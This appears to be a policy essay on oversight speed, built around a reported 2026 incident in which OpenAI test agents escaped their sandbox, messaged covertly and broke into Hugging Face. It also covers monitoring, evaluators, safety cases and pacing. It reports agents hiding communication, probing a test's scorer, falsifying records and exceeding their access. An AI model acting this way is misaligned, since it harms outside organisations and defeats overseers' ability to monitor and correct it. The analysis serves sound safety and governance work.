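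Suppose overseers need 30 days to notice a problem and respond. A research group completes three of the ten-day research cycles in that time. It completes seven if thinking becomes 30 times faster, and 15 if better algorithms also cut testing to 18 hours. If AI also took over the checking and did it instantly, the group would complete about 32.

### How long people took to notice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report OpenAI published the same day give dates for the attack and several earlier warning signs. The last row of the table covers a separate incident in September.

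| What the agents did | Began | OpenAI staff first noticed | OpenAI stopped it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged unauthorised messages | 12 May | Late May | 5 July | August |
| Took control of an internal software service | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | 19 July | 19 July | 20 July | August |
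| Reached the internet from a training run | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September |

On 27 June, a day after the agents took control of the software service, a monitoring tool first alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later.

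Another team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a service outage on 5 July did not know about the message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, and the agents built a new one on 8 July. Much of the delay therefore came from how people judged the warnings and passed them on, and faster detection would not have removed that part.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI's confirmation came roughly ten days after the break-in. OpenAI says it informed Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in.

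Every major AI lab has reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest breach took at least three months to become public.

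OpenAI noticed the September incident much sooner, but one case is weak evidence of a lasting improvement. The table also includes only incidents that somebody found. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions it found in a review of its agents' past activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

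### Reading what the agents wrote

OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 8 and 13 July, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Reading the agents' posts at one minute each would take one person 1,167 hours, or about 29 forty-hour weeks. The agents posted about nine a minute on average, so nine people would have had to read around the clock to keep up. A file, or a message in the agents' own shorthand, would probably take longer than a minute to read.

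Besides the messages, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, each extremely long. If a transcript took four hours to read, the full set would take one person two and a half years of full-time work. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they handed much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". They used about $400,000 worth of AI computing, which OpenAI provided free.

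People can notice an attack without reading every message, but they need some way to choose which ones to read, and at this scale they have to rely on AI to choose.

### Measuring what new models can do

Overseers also need to know what a model can do before they decide how closely to watch it. One widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it.

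In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 15% to 95%.

Longer tasks take longer to prepare because someone has to measure how long people take to do them. If METR added 20 tasks of 40 hours each and had three people try each one, the attempts would take 2,400 hours of paid work, or 60 working weeks. Many people could work at once, but each attempt would still take a full working week. AI agents may finish sooner, unless the task includes a training run or some other slow experiment.

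The models keep improving while people build the tests. Anthropic has estimated that the models' time horizon doubles roughly every four months. If a new set of tasks took a year to build, the horizon would double three times before it was ready, so a set designed for a horizon of 16 hours would have to cover 128 hours.

Test designers can also find it hard to tell a difficult task from an impossible one. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had correctly solved before the July attack. METR explains that some of these were impossible by mistake, because it can be hard to establish whether a software flaw can be exploited. The 198 tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so mistakes in the test seem to have contributed to the attack.

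Some failures appear only after long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that was trained for long-running tasks and used by a limited number of staff. It failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Overseers cannot shorten this observation much if a problem takes days of work to appear.

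### The pauses of 2026

On 25 July, five days after linking its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI responded to that month's attack by shutting down all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused other training, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Work that OpenAI paused | Length of pause | What it did before restarting |
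|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Secured and attacked its own research systems, and extended monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Ran smaller tests of models' behaviour and set new safety and security requirements |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, to 1 October | Had AI agents try to escape, repaired the flaws they found, and improved monitoring and shutdown systems |

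OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the restart on 28 August, when some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The third pause, which followed the September incident, lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

None of these pauses stopped all of the company's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the first pause. OpenAI says the security work was very expensive and greatly delayed its work. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

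Anthropic at first argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, Axios reported on 19 August. Less than two weeks later, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

AI can also help with the repairs it makes necessary. The agents that OpenAI used to attack its own defences in September found previously unknown flaws, which probably helped the company finish within 11 days. Engineers can test a security fix on a computer, so faster thinking should shorten such work considerably. It would do less to shorten the wait for evidence about how a model behaves over weeks of use.

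OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

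### Letting AI watch AI

AI monitors can examine far more activity than people can read. In the system OpenAI introduced after the attack, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

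An hour would be much better than nine days. In July, more than 11 hours passed between the agents' first access to private information on Hugging Face's systems and their first commands there. But at nine messages a minute, the agents would still have exchanged about 540 messages in an hour. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop tests automatically if staff do not respond, so the research would be held up when staff are slow, but the response would not.

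Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, though OpenAI says this varies a lot. On a fixed number of chips, that would reduce the amount of work by about a sixth, which is a small loss if monitoring prevents a two-week pause.

OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. However, it had already used its investigation to improve how the monitors recognise the behaviour involved, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test. The June alert also shows that people can receive a correct warning and decide to let the agents continue.

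False alarms make this more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs a million agents a day and ten of them do something dangerous. Its monitor catches nearly all of the ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless agents. Staff would receive about 1,010 alerts a day, 1,000 of them false. If each alert took 30 minutes to check, the company would need 63 people working eight-hour shifts. It would then face the same choices as a company with a backlog of code to review.

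The main objection to AI monitoring is that the monitors may fail in ways nobody notices. They could miss the same problems as the models they watch, or read a record that an agent has altered. METR found small-scale falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Attacks by outside testers would help find such weaknesses, but the testers would have to repeat them as the models improved.

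### Evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company and can inspect models and records that the public never sees. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having them, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*.

The Hugging Face investigation shows why they could be useful. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as searching for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's automatic scorer worked. If agents also look for ways to deceive the scorer, hiding the answers would not be enough to prevent another attack.

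Gaining access took time. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. They returned twice in August to clarify how the data was compiled and to obtain a more complete set. METR published its report on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Evaluators already working at OpenAI could have started at once, and might have challenged the decision not to stop the test in June.

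The main concern about outside investigators is their independence. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR also acknowledges that it needs good relationships with AI companies and that it considered whether its wording might discourage them from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

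A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wants investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggests that the law may have to require this. METR has also asked for more access. It says investigators should be able to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

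### Safety cases

Evaluators who lack the power to stop work can still deliver their findings too late. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use. A company that needs an approved safety case to continue cannot move faster than people can judge the evidence. The version OpenAI applied to its largest run in August was weaker because the company set the requirements and judged the evidence itself.

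The main difficulty is that the evidence may cover only the failures people already know about. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether models would attack the surrounding computer systems when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A safety case based on that test would have been persuasive. But the UK AI Security Institute later found that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cybersecurity filters off, carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs of a different simulation, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported.

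Under some proposals, outside assessors would cap the risk of a catastrophe, for example at 1% per company per month. A company would need about 25 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that its monthly risk was below 1%, and its models would change many times before then. So the assessors would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments that give models a chance to misbehave, and on their own judgement about how far that evidence applies.

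### Agreeing on a slower pace

AI companies have begun to describe slower development as "pacing", and Axios reports that all the leading ones signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines several proposals from the AI Futures Project:

- Companies could temporarily stop improving their most advanced models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
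- They could reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and published safety research, for example 70% and 25%.
- They could use older models for AI research, for example ones that are nine months behind.
- Outside assessors could enforce the monthly limit on risk.

Slower development gives people more time to notice problems, build tests and do safety research. Gan's model shows how much the benefit depends on the safety research. The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that is better than top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. These figures describe a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not estimates of the real risk.

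In the scenario, a company must reduce the danger of its final model about 57-fold, or halve it 5.8 times, to meet a limit of roughly 1% a month. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take almost three months, and the whole reduction about 17. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can take at most 30 months, which leaves enough time. But nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the work would take about 34 months, and a rival would catch up before the company could meet the limit.

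One policy in the model is to do the safety research first and then develop AI at the usual speed. The company's computing power grows while it waits, which reduces the loss from the delay. If computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can follow the normal schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose all the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of the value over the full five years.

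Delay can also add danger. A company that pauses development may still be running a model that could cause harm, and each extra month of running it adds to the risk. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to reduce the danger by more than the delay adds.

The timing of a pause matters too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same 18-month scenario, in which AI speeds up its own development. The first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half only about three, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. If overseers again took 54 days to act, the time between the agents' first message and the removal of their message board, more than half of those three months would pass before they did.

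The main objection to pacing is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Gan's model supports the objection. In it, three competing companies finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months if they followed the shared rule that was best for them as a group. If only one adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less than if all three did.

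In the same model, halving the share of computing power that goes to improving AI also delays the end of the period by only about four months, because the supply of chips keeps growing. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in September that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI and sets no penalties.
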